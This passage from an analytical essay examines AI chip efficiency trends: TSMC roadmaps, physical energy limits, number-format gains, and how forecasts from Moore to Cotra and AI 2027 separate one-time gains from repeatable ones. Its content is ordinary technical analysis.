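| A13 | 2029 | A14 | not given | about 1.06x |
| A12 | 2029 | N3P | 2.3x | not given |

The A14 row comes from TSMC (2025), and the A13 and N2U rows come from TSMC (2026). The A16 and A12 figures come from *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The article also gives a smaller A14 gain of 1.3x, measured against N2P, an improved version of N2.

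TSMC's roadmap shows no slowdown in energy efficiency gains. A14's gain over N2, which entered volume production in late 2025, is up to 13% a year, and A12's gain over N3P, a process from 2024, is 18% a year. Both rates are higher than the 10% a year that Dally credited to manufacturing between 2012 and 2024, though TSMC's figures are targets and Dally's describes finished chips.

Growth in transistor density has slowed sharply. TSMC promises a little over 20% more transistors per area in the three years from N2 to A14, or about 6% a year. The names (2 and 1.4 nanometres) would imply a doubling. Wafer prices are also rising, by up to 20% in 2027 according to IT之家. If an A14 wafer costs 20% more than an N2 wafer, the cost per transistor stays about the same.

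On-chip memory, known as SRAM, shrinks even more slowly than logic. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective on an optimistic 2021 essay about Moore's law, notes that one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes used the same SRAM cell as its 5-nanometre process. The 2-nanometre generation improves SRAM density by just under 20%, and A14 adds another 28%, so density increases about 1.5x from 2020 to 2028. The retrospective also reports that the industry roadmap has delayed its target of an 8-nanometre wire half-pitch from 2028 to 2033.

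According to the roadmap, the delay is due to other methods that have reduced the need to shrink wires. One is backside power delivery, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip and frees space on the front. A16 and A12 both use it. Moving the wiring is a one-time change, so part of the progress that the roadmap projects under g arguably belongs with the other one-time gains.

NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, still follows the old trend. NVIDIA says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell had two years earlier with the same number of full-size compute dies (two). That is 27% growth a year, the same rate as in Epoch AI's 2023 data, although the count may include Rubin's separate input and output dies. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.8 times the B200's speed, or 33% growth a year. But Rubin benefits from the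 move to 3 nanometres, and TSMC promises much smaller density gains after 2 nanometres.

Package size is growing faster than transistor density. Chipmakers measure packages in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 reticles for 2028, enough for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. Rubin has two compute dies, so the computing power of a package could rise fivefold without better transistors, although the buyer would still pay for ten dies and the electricity to run them.

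Part of the gain from packaging comes from better efficiency, because moving data a shorter distance takes less energy. TSMC says that moving optical links from the circuit board into the package doubles their power efficiency, but this is also a one-time gain. Packaging schedules can also slip. In 2025, TSMC announced plans to start volume production of its wafer-sized package in 2027, but it now gives 2029.

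### Epoch AI's projection for GPUs

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* asks when shrinking transistors will stop making GPUs faster. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and measures FP32 speed on ordinary circuits, leaving out tensor cores. Two variables, the number of cores and the process size, explain 95% of the variation in speed:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 · log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 · log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

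The number of cores doubled every 2.7 years, and the process size halved every 4.8 years. With these trends, the formula gives growth of 34% a year, about four-fifths of it from cores. This division is somewhat artificial, because smaller transistors are the main reason a chip can hold more cores.

Epoch AI then sets a limit on each trend. Process size cannot fall below 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and in most of the simulations it stops between that and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors. The smallest cores in the data have about 600,000 transistors, while cores in GPUs used for machine learning have at least 2.4 million.

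In a thousand simulations, the fastest GPUs reach the first limit at a median date of 2030 and the second at a median date of 2033. Progress in these simulations ends between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

The projected limit is 100 to 1,000 trillion FP32 operations per second on ordinary circuits, and several chips have already passed the lower figure. The speeds below are in trillions of these operations per second.

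| Chip | Year | Speed | Compute dies | Speed per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 67 | 1 | 67 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 160 | 8 small ones | 20 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2 | 31 |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 2025 | 125 | 1 | 125 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 2 | 65 |

The figures for the H100, the MI300X and the B200 come from Epoch AI's later dataset, which also lists a Chinese chip, the Biren BR100, at 260 trillion in 2022.

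Multi-die packages explain part of this. Rubin would fall well short of 100 trillion with one die, and the MI300X divides its work among eight. But NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, reaches 125 trillion with a single die. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* lists that die's area as 750 square millimetres, which is smaller than the H100's, and its transistor count as 92.2 billion. So the lower end of the projected limit was too low even for a single die on a 5-nanometre-class process.

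The fitted formula predicts that this card, with about 24,000 cores, should reach roughly 65 trillion operations per second, about half its actual speed. The formula has no term for clock speed, and the card runs at up to 2.85 GHz, which is fast for a GPU. The card has about 3.8 million transistors per core, so by Epoch AI's criterion designers have not yet exhausted the second source of growth.

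No GPU has exceeded the upper figure so far. It is eight times the RTX PRO 6000's speed, and a single die would not reach it until 2033 if speeds kept growing at about 29% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the fastest GPUs. A package with several dies could reach it sooner. Ten dies like the RTX PRO 6000's, in one of TSMC's planned 14-reticle packages, would have a combined speed of 1,250 trillion floating-point operations per second.

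Epoch AI anticipated the objection about larger chips and replied that they don't improve performance per dollar, which is what matters for progress in computing. That seems right. It also replied that a chip ten times as large would be only about three times as fast. This is true of a single processor core but not of a GPU, which works in parallel. NVIDIA, for example, doubled the B200's speed by adding a second die.

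A deeper problem is treating process size as a physical length. Transistor gates on a 3-nanometre process are about 48 nanometres apart, and the industry's 2022 roadmap expected that spacing to be 38 nanometres by 2037. Epoch AI defends the choice by showing that process size has closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor. But density depends on the spacing, and Dally pointed out that this shrinks much more slowly than the process names suggest. TSMC could reach a "0.7-nanometre" process on schedule with only a fraction of the density that the name implies.

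Density could also keep rising after transistors reach their minimum size. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the writer Veedrac that it could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack transistors in layers, a possibility the GPU model leaves out. The model's projection is best read as a warning that gains from shrinking transistors in a single layer could end in the early 2030s. Its figure for maximum speed is already a poor guide, particularly for AI, which runs mostly on the tensor cores that the model excludes.

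### The energy limit of present-day transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a limit on operations per joule, which more silicon cannot get around. Their model covers CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all digital chips, and adds the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

E = Q · N + C_L · L · N · V²

Q is the energy of one transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the voltage. The model assumes one wire per switch. Leakage is small enough at the limit to leave out.

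| Variable | Value on current chips | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 10^−16 joules or more | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, N | not given | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C_L | 2 × 10^−10 farads per metre | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 |
| Wire length per switch, L | about 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage, V | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

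The lower end of the range for N, 30, is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch in any cycle. Real chips also need control circuits. An H100 has 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of them serve FP16, that third is still about ten times as many as a 16-bit multiplier needs. The upper end, 3,000, allows for this overhead and for a larger share of transistors switching.

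1. Take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. Q is then 1.7 × 10^−19 joules and N is 300, so the transistors use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation.
2. The middle values for the wires also give about 5 × 10^−17 joules.
3. The total is about 10^−16 joules, or nearly 10^16 operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from across each range. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, about half the result from using the middle value of each range, because in most draws one of the two terms in the sum is much larger than the other.

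To compare this limit with the H100, which has no FP4, they convert the limit to FP16. They assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the bit width, as the size of a multiplier does. FP16 has four times as many bits, so each operation takes 16 times the energy, and the limit becomes 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule. The H100 performs about 10^15 FP16 operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so the limit is about 207 times its efficiency. They give a 50% chance that progress stops before that point, and their summary gives a range of 50x to 1,000x for the remaining gain.

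Efficiency grew 30% a year from the A100 to the B200. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 20 years from the H100's release, so chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s. The ends of the range give dates of about 2037 and 2048. If progress came only from manufacturing, at the 13% a year projected for A14, the same gain would take more than 40 years. A forecast of the next decade therefore depends more on the growth rate than on the limit.

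The estimate excludes several technologies that could get past the limit, including optical links, analogue circuits and computing inside the memory. It may also overstate the gains for real work, because the model counts only the short wires of the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy used to access main memory, about 5 picojoules per bit. On an H100, fetching one 16-bit number from main memory uses as much energy as about 110 operations. At the limit, the same fetch would use as much energy as about 23,000 operations. For AI jobs to gain the full 207x, chips would have to reuse each number some 200 times more often, or memory access would have to improve by a similar factor.

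### Mixing number formats

A forecaster who forgets the conversion to FP16 would divide the FP4 limit of 4.7 × 10^15 by the H100's FP16 efficiency and get about 3,300x, which is 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of 2.3. The extra factor of 16 is the gain from going from 16 bits to 4. If the forecaster then multiplies by another 4x for lower precision, as a separate source of progress, they count the precision gain twice and get a total of over 13,000x.

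The calculation is safe only if both figures use the same format. The table assumes a B200 running at 1,000 watts.

| Chip and format | Operations per joule | Limit in the same format | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | about 207x |
| H100, FP8 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | about 410x |
| B200, FP16 | 2.25 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | about 130x |
| B200, FP4 | 9 × 10^12 | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 520x |

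The B200 seems to have four times as much room for efficiency gains in FP4 as in FP16. Under the model's assumptions, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts energy use by a factor of 16, but on the B200 it cuts energy use by only a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 4 is a gain from lower precision that the hardware has not achieved, and some of it may be unachievable. The FP16 row is therefore the better measure of how much repeatable progress is left, and a forecaster who uses the FP4 row should not add a further gain for switching to FP4.

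The same confusion makes old forecasts hard to score. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* tries to grade a prediction, made in response to the 2021 essay, that operations per joule had a 65% chance of rising about tenfold by 2028. In a fixed format, they have risen 2.9x so far and are on course for about 8x by 2028, according to an estimate the author obtained from the AI model Claude. The gain is already about 8x if the A100's 8-bit speed is compared with the B300's 4-bit speed.

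### Landauer's limit

Forethought rounds the 200x estimate to two orders of magnitude of improvement within the current paradigm, then asks how much further other technologies could go. The answer depends on Landauer's principle, the thermodynamic result that erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

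1. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits.
2. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds up to 10 erasures per operation.
3. Dividing 3 × 10^20 by 10 gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.
4. Current chips manage about 10^13, which leaves a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs. Forethought's headline figure is about 6.

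Forethought doesn't give a number format for the 10^13 figure. It is close to the B200's 9 × 10^12 in FP4, but the limit was calculated for FP8, and the B200 reaches only half that figure in ordinary FP8. Matching the formats raises the room left from 6.5 to 6.8 OOMs. The mismatch has a small effect because the number of erasures grows in proportion to the bit width, not its square.

The two estimates also start from different baselines, 1.4 × 10^12 for the 2 OOMs and 10^13 for the 6.5 OOMs. Subtracting 2 from 6.5 suggests that new technologies could add 4.5 OOMs beyond CMOS, but a direct comparison in 4-bit arithmetic, with 5 erasures per operation, gives about 4.1 OOMs.

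The allowance for intermediate steps is a bigger concern. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier produces 64 one-bit products and adds them up, discarding nearly all of those bits. A circuit that erases only 10 bits per operation would have to be largely reversible, or able to recover its intermediate results instead of discarding them. Reliable switching also takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, according to Ho and colleagues. With 100 erasures per operation and ten times the minimum energy, the limit falls to 3 × 10^17, or 4.5 OOMs above 10^13.

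Fully reversible computing could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, since the limit applies only to erasing information. No AI chip on TSMC's or NVIDIA's roadmap works this way. A forecaster should not put the 2 OOMs and the other four on the same trend line, because the 2 OOMs come from extrapolating a technology that has improved for eight decades, while the other four would require one that nobody has yet built at scale.

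### Memory and price

Buyers can lose much of a chip's theoretical gain to slow memory and higher prices long before the gains reach a physical limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured memory speed and price for NVIDIA's fastest datacentre GPU of each year. The last column shows each trend compounded over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025.

| Measure, fastest GPU of each year | Growth per year | Growth over 18 years |
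|---|---|---|
| Peak FP16 speed | 68.7% | about 12,000x |
| Memory capacity | 29.8% | about 110x |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | about 106x |
| Launch price | 22.7% | about 40x |
| Rated power | 8.6% | about 4.4x |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | about 2.7x |

Before adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 300 times as much peak arithmetic in 2025 as in 2007, but less than three times as much memory bandwidth. Training on large batches benefits mostly from the added arithmetic, while text generation benefits mostly from the added bandwidth.

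Bandwidth has grown partly through jumps. In 2016 NVIDIA switched its main datacentre chips to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies beside the processor and connects them with a very wide interface. The first such GPUs had more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier ones. Rubin uses a newer generation of HBM that doubles the width of the interface. NVIDIA's specification page lists 19.2 terabytes per second for Rubin, and the company's technical blog lists up to 22. These figures are 2.4 to 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth, well above the trend for a two-year step. Rubin's memory capacity stays at Blackwell Ultra's 288 gigabytes.

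The density of main memory now doubles only about once a decade, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, so most of the improvement in memory has to come from taller stacks and wider connections. Manufacturers are working on memory with several layers of cells on one die, which could make density grow faster.

Launch prices include NVIDIA's margin, so the 23% a year doesn't measure manufacturing costs. Electricity also sets a lower bound on the total cost of computing, however far chip prices fall. Ho and colleagues compare an H100's price of $30,000 in 2023 with about $3,000 for the electricity to run it for five years. If hardware became ten times cheaper per operation but used the same energy per operation, electricity would make up half the total cost, and further cuts in hardware prices could at most halve that total.

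## Is every steady trend made of one-time gains?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that chipmakers have since added only "one-off features that exhaust quickly", of which he names six. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who worked on some of these gains himself, developing popular methods for running models at low numerical precision.

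| Feature | What it does | First on NVIDIA's chips | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit precision | halves the width of FP32 | 2016 | narrower formats have overtaken it |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | stacks memory beside the processor | 2016 | new generations every few years |
| Tensor cores | multiply small matrices in one instruction | 2017 | 1.2x to 1.3x from instruction overhead |
| 8-bit precision | halves the width again | 2016 (INT8), 2022 (FP8) | 4-bit formats are overtaking it |
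| Tensor memory accelerator | copies blocks of data without occupying the chip's threads | 2022 | little, once copying no longer delays the arithmetic |
| 4-bit precision | halves the width again | 2024 (FP4) | two more halvings at most |

The dates don't fit a peak in 2018 very well. NVIDIA's chips had 16-bit arithmetic, HBM, tensor cores and 8-bit integer instructions by 2017, so four of the six features appeared before the supposed peak. Performance per dollar has also kept rising. Peak 16-bit speed rose 18-fold from the V100 of 2017 to the B200 of 2024, and both chips have tensor cores. If prices rose 23% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for flagships, a dollar bought about four times as much speed in 2024 as in 2017, so speed per dollar also grew 23% a year. Dettmers has a stronger case for a slowdown, since speed per dollar grew 41% a year over the whole period from 2007, which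 includes the switch to FP16 and the arrival of tensor cores.

Dettmers gives three reasons why no new features will follow. First, his own research identified the best combinations of number format and block size, and chipmakers have adopted them, so any further change would trade memory for speed or the reverse. Second, smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel, and fast arithmetic is useless if memory can't supply the data quickly enough. Third, ideas within one field tend to refine each other and bring smaller and smaller improvements. He expects some progress from better HBM and packaging, and from the design of whole server racks until 2026 or 2027. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he adds that he left efficiency research in 2024 partly because it had reached diminishing returns.

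NVIDIA's Rubin, the first new generation since the essay, goes against the forecast. Its peak 16-bit speed is 1.8 times the B200's, and none of the six features explains the increase. Its performance per dollar will depend on its price.

### How much can better utilisation add?

Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that developers use only a small part of what their chips can do. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach about 20% of the chips' peak performance, and inference is often below 10%. Fu expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to deliver the next tenfold improvement.

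Better utilisation alone can't make training ten times as fast. A run that uses 20% of a chip's peak performance can become at most 5 times as fast on the same chip, or 3.5 times as fast if it reaches 70%, the top of the range Epoch AI gives. Spread over five years, a 3.5-fold gain would add 28% a year, about as much as recent improvements in chips, and would then stop.

Earlier increases in peak speed created part of this headroom. Suppose a job spends half its time on matrix multiplication, at 80% of the BF16 peak, and half on steps with almost no arithmetic. Its utilisation is 40%. In FP4 the multiplications run four times as fast, so the whole job runs 1.6 times as fast. But the peak has quadrupled, so utilisation falls to 16% and the apparent headroom rises from 2.5x to 6.25x. A forecaster who multiplies the fourfold format gain by 6.25 will expect a 25-fold speedup over BF16, when the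 maximum is tenfold.

Inference has more theoretical headroom, but slow memory accounts for much of it. An H100 must process about 300 tokens together to keep its multipliers busy, so a service that generates text for 24 users at a time can reach at most about 8% of peak. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate on The MAD Podcast, Dettmers stressed the limits of moving data and Fu stressed unused capacity. These are largely the same problem, because multipliers are often idle until data arrives.

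Fu also argues that current models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and because the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 GPUs, had yet to produce results. If models trail chips by two years and performance per dollar grows 40% a year, the cost of training would still fall by about half even if chips stopped improving today. But the lag only delays the effect of a slowdown, and larger clusters reflect higher spending, not greater efficiency.

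### The objection from Moore's law

Dettmers's argument assumes that people can recognise one-time gains. The main objection is that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, probably consisted of such gains too. Different people notice different factors at different times and call them one-time. A forecaster who removes all of them, and adds nothing for the unknown gains that will replace them, will always predict a slowdown. If efficiency grows 50% a year and the forecaster removes half of that growth on a log scale, the forecast drops to 22% a year. After a decade, it underestimates efficiency by a factor of 7.6.

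Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel after whom the law is named, described several such changes in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). Chipmakers stopped pressing the mask against the wafer and began projecting the pattern with light, which helped reduce defects and made larger chips practical. Better ways of isolating components removed unused space between them. The new metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor allowed even tighter packing. Much later, in the 2010s, FinFETs cut leakage. A manufacturer could make each of these changes only once, yet the number of components on a chip kept doubling.

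Engineers have also been wrong about where progress would end. Moore admits that some, himself included, expected conventional optics to fail at about one micron. In 1995 he expected it to fail below 0.18 microns. Transistor gates on a 3-nanometre process are now about 0.048 microns apart, and chipmakers reached that density partly by switching to extreme ultraviolet light.

Data from other industries also support the objection. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, to forecast later costs from earlier ones. Each forecast extended the average change over the previous five years, without considering why costs were falling. After making more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, they concluded that breaks in trend do occur but are not large or common enough to invalidate the method.

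They also derived the expected size of the error. If K is the typical year-to-year variation in the logarithm of cost, m the number of years of data and τ the number of years ahead, then

mean squared error = K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. For transistors, K is 0.24. A ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 with 18 years of data, and 6.4 with only five.

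Farmer and Lafond probably understate how often trends fail. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, which would exclude some that improved for a while and then stalled. Their method also doesn't use what a forecaster may know about the sources of a trend. If a decade's growth included the cut from 32 bits to 4, extending the trend for another decade would overshoot eightfold, well above the usual error of 2.7x.

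### Moore's forecast of 1975

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) removed a one-time gain from his own trend. The number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year since 1959, growing about 65,000-fold. Moore divided this growth into three factors.

| Source | Gain, 1959–1975 | Share of logarithm | Moore's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20x | 27% | no change in trend |
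| Finer lines | 32x | 31% | at least as much again |
| "Cleverness" in circuits and devices | about 100x | 42% | at most 4x more |

Cleverness mostly meant wasting less of the chip's area. By 1975 the densest product was a memory chip called a charge-coupled device (CCD), whose components sat side by side with no contacts between them. Little wasted space was left to remove, so Moore predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade.

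The slowdown came immediately. Larger chips and finer lines had together contributed a 640-fold gain in components per chip over 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the 32,000 components of the 1975 CCD would grow to about 100 million by 1995, compared with 34 billion if the count doubled every year. The 64-megabit memory chip that Moore expected in 1995 to see within a year or so has about 134 million components, counting one transistor and one capacitor per bit.

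Moore's published forecast was less accurate than his method. He knew that Intel had two denser CCD memories on the way, so he postponed the slowdown by five years. Then engineers discovered that radiation from packaging materials corrupted the data in CCDs, and the new memories never went on sale.

No new source of gains made up for the loss of cleverness. But the two factors Moore kept included one-time steps of their own, such as the switch to projection printing. One of those factors, die size, has since reached a limit, because each of the B200's dies is already about as large as the equipment can print. The number of factors also depends on how people classify them. Mollick (2006) lists technical innovation as a fourth factor, separate from cleverness.

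Similarly, when supply voltage stopped falling, growth in computation per joule roughly halved, and new transistor designs haven't restored the old rate.

### A model of arriving gains

A simple model can account for both the long trends and the slowdowns. Suppose one-time gains arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each adds an average of μ to the logarithm of efficiency. Then

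average growth in log efficiency per year = λ · μ

Four gains a year of 0.1 each raise log efficiency by 0.4 a year, which is 49% growth in efficiency. Each gain is one-time, but the trend continues as long as new gains of similar size keep arriving. *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990) describes a whole economy in much the same way. The logarithm of national output in the model follows a random walk with upward drift, and the drift depends on how large and how likely innovations are.

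The table assumes gains of equal size. The same average growth can also come from a few large gains, which makes growth much harder to predict.

| | Many small gains | Few large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gains per year (λ) | 4 | 0.2 |
| Size of each gain | 1.1x | 7.4x |
| Average growth per year | 49% | 49% |
| Typical error after ten years | 1.9x | 17x |
| Chance of no gain in ten years | almost zero | 14% |

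Farmer and Lafond's data give a rough idea of which column a technology belongs in. If equal-sized gains caused all the year-to-year variation, the yearly trend would be λμ and the variation K would be μ√λ, so dividing the trend by K and squaring gives λ. For transistors, whose log cost fell by 0.50 a year, λ is about 4.3 gains a year, each worth 12%. For hard disks it is 3.3, and for computer memory 1.4. Market price swings make these estimates too low, while gradual adoption makes them too high. Still, the cost of a transistor seems to have fallen through many small improvements. Hard disks also had several sources of progress. A reader of The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of chips, lists better magnetic media, heads, encoding and track density, and more platters per drive.

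NVIDIA's AI chips look more like the column with a few large gains. Dally's list for 2012 to 2024 has only three one-time sources of efficiency: number formats at 32x, complex instructions at 12.5x and sparsity at 2x. Together they added about 75% a year. The two larger sources began to contribute around 2016, and sparsity, the smallest, arrived in 2020. A new 2x gain every four years would add only 19% a year. Three sources are too few to estimate λ or μ reliably, but there is little reason to assume that the next one will provide another 12x or 32x.

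The arrival rate also depends on money. Moore noted in 1995 that a typical manufacturing tool had cost $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, though it processed about as many wafers per hour. He came to believe that finance would determine the pace of progress. So even if λ has been steady in the past, it may not stay steady if spending on research and factories stops growing.

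### Four tests for classifying a gain

The model suggests checking four things before extending a trend:

- whether the source has a hard floor or ceiling;
- how many steps remain before it gets there;
- what share of recent growth the source supplied;
- whether successors are already in development.

If a source of efficiency gains has a log gain of R left and has been contributing b per year, it will last R/b years at that pace. The growth rate will then fall by that source's share of it, unless something replaces the source.

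Moore's "cleverness" is a useful comparison because its outcome is known. Its numbers are almost identical to those for number formats today.

| Test | Cleverness, 1975 | Number formats, 2026 | Process nodes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | no unused area | 1 bit | size of atoms, energy per switch |
| Gain left | at most 4x | at most 4x in peak speed | roughly 200x in energy efficiency |
| Share of recent growth | 42% | 41% | 13%, or about 35% by transistor count |
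| Time left at past pace | about 5 years | about 5 years | over 40 years at 13% a year |
| Successors | none in sight | nothing below FP4 on Rubin | A16, A14 and A12, then stacked transistors |

Number formats fail all four tests. The estimate of a remaining fourfold gain is also optimistic, since current training methods give little reason to expect a net benefit below 4 bits. A forecaster should remove the format gain from the trend, as Moore removed the gain from cleverness. Some other kind of gain may arrive, but past halvings of the bit width are no evidence for it, so its size and date need a separate estimate.

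Process nodes are a repeatable source of gains, although each node is a one-time gain. TSMC can introduce A14 only once, just as NVIDIA can introduce FP4 only once. But number formats can lose only so many bits, while manufacturers have several more nodes planned and no fixed limit after that. The objection from Moore's law is strongest here, and a forecaster who excluded FinFETs or backside power delivery as unrepeatable would probably predict too little progress.

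Even if a trend in process nodes passes the tests, a forecast should start from recent rates for the measure being forecast rather than the historical growth rate. Voltage has almost stopped falling, and density is now growing much more slowly than energy efficiency.

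## How do published forecasts treat the two kinds of gain, and how should they?

Published forecasts of AI computing power mostly assume that hardware improves by 28% to 44% a year. This is close to the historical rate for chips, which is 30% to 39% a year excluding gains from number formats, sparsity, the arrival of tensor cores and extra dies. But few forecasters state which number format their trend is based on, and several of the newest forecasting models combine better chips and higher spending in one figure.

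### Cotra and Davidson

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report was the best-known AI forecast of its time. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, which summarises the model, Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after growing by about six orders of magnitude. That rate is 32% a year, or 16-fold in a decade, so the ceiling hardly affects a forecast of the next ten or twenty years.

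Cotra also described how chips could become about 144 times as cost-effective in roughly 20 years. Better transistors would contribute 3x, and designing chips for deep learning, with lower precision and faster links between chips, would contribute 6x. The remaining 8x would come from three changes that make chips cheaper once progress slows, each worth about 2x: makers can spread their research costs over more years, buyers can keep each chip for longer, and larger production runs and further tuning reduce costs.

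Transistors account for only 22% of this gain on a log scale, or less than 6% a year. Nearly all the other sources have a ceiling, so Cotra's smooth curve consists mostly of one-time gains. The listed gains also fall short of the curve, which doubles every 2.5 years and so reaches 256x in 20 years.

The rate has held up well. Epoch AI fitted FP32 speed per dollar across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of 2.46 years. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that Cotra came close on both spending and the price of computation. The large error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had expected 1.3-fold.

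Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* builds on Cotra's framework. According to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published its summary, the model simulates hardware research, software research and spending together, so chips improve faster as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson puts an A100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s for $1 an hour. That is a third of the chip's 16-bit peak, the same utilisation Cotra assumed.

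A model like Davidson's can also repeat one-time gains, though this is harder to notice than in a trend line. If the model's estimate of the returns to hardware research comes from years that include the introduction of tensor cores, its simulated researchers can achieve that gain again.

### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI training can keep growing through 2030 comes closest to separating the two kinds of gain. It estimates the power needed for a training run in 2030 from three changes:

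1. Peak speed per watt grew 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024. Continuing to 2030 gives about 4x.
2. Training moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which gives 2x once.
3. Training runs last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more time.

Together, these changes cut the power needed for a given amount of training by a factor of 24. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster with 27 megawatts of capacity. A run 5,000 times as large would then need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts.

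The first change is a repeatable trend, and the second is a one-time gain limited in both size and time. The trend has since continued, with 16-bit speed per watt rising about 26% a year from the H100 to the B200. Epoch AI left out 4-bit training because in 2024 it was unclear whether it would be useful in practice.

For chip supply, the study instead assumes that the speed of new chips grows 44% a year, with no separate step for FP8. An appendix counts each company's chips in H100-equivalents at 16-bit speed, but the calculation of how many chips a training run needs uses the H100's FP8 speed, which is twice as high. Completing a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation would take about 16 million H100s in FP8, or 32 million in 16-bit arithmetic.

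The number of H100s is the same whether performance is measured in FP16 or FP8, but converting other chips into H100 equivalents can go wrong if the format is unclear. Epoch AI cites a report that Amazon's clusters of 100,000 Trainium2 chips would each reach 65 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Each cluster would equal 66,000 H100s if that figure is for FP16, or 33,000 if it is for FP8.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

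*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, appeared in April 2025 with several supporting forecasts. In one of them, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027. This growth is the product of 1.65x a year from chip production and 1.35x from chip efficiency. Dean took the efficiency rate from Epoch AI's historical trend.

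Dean checked the efficiency rate against the FP16 performance of NVIDIA's chips. The H100 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, and Dean expected Rubin to reach 6,000 trillion. Rubin would also have about 2.4 times as much silicon, so the gain per unit of area would be 2.5x in three years, or 1.35x a year. Dividing by area matters because the forecast already counts extra silicon under chip production, so including it in the efficiency rate would count it twice.

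The forecast has no separate step for a format change and no ceiling. It makes only one small allowance for a new source of efficiency. Dean expected AI to help design specialised inference chips in 2027, which would raise the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's efficiency.

Rubin's actual 16-bit speed is 4,000 trillion operations per second. If Dean's figure for the silicon area is right, the gain per unit of area is 1.7x, or 19% a year. But Dean measures the world's stock in TPP, which weights each operation by its number of bits. Rubin's 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second in training give it a TPP of 140,000, or 8.9 times the H100's. A forecast that each Rubin chip would equal six H100s was 50% too high by 16-bit speed and a third too low by TPP.

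### Models from 2025 and 2026

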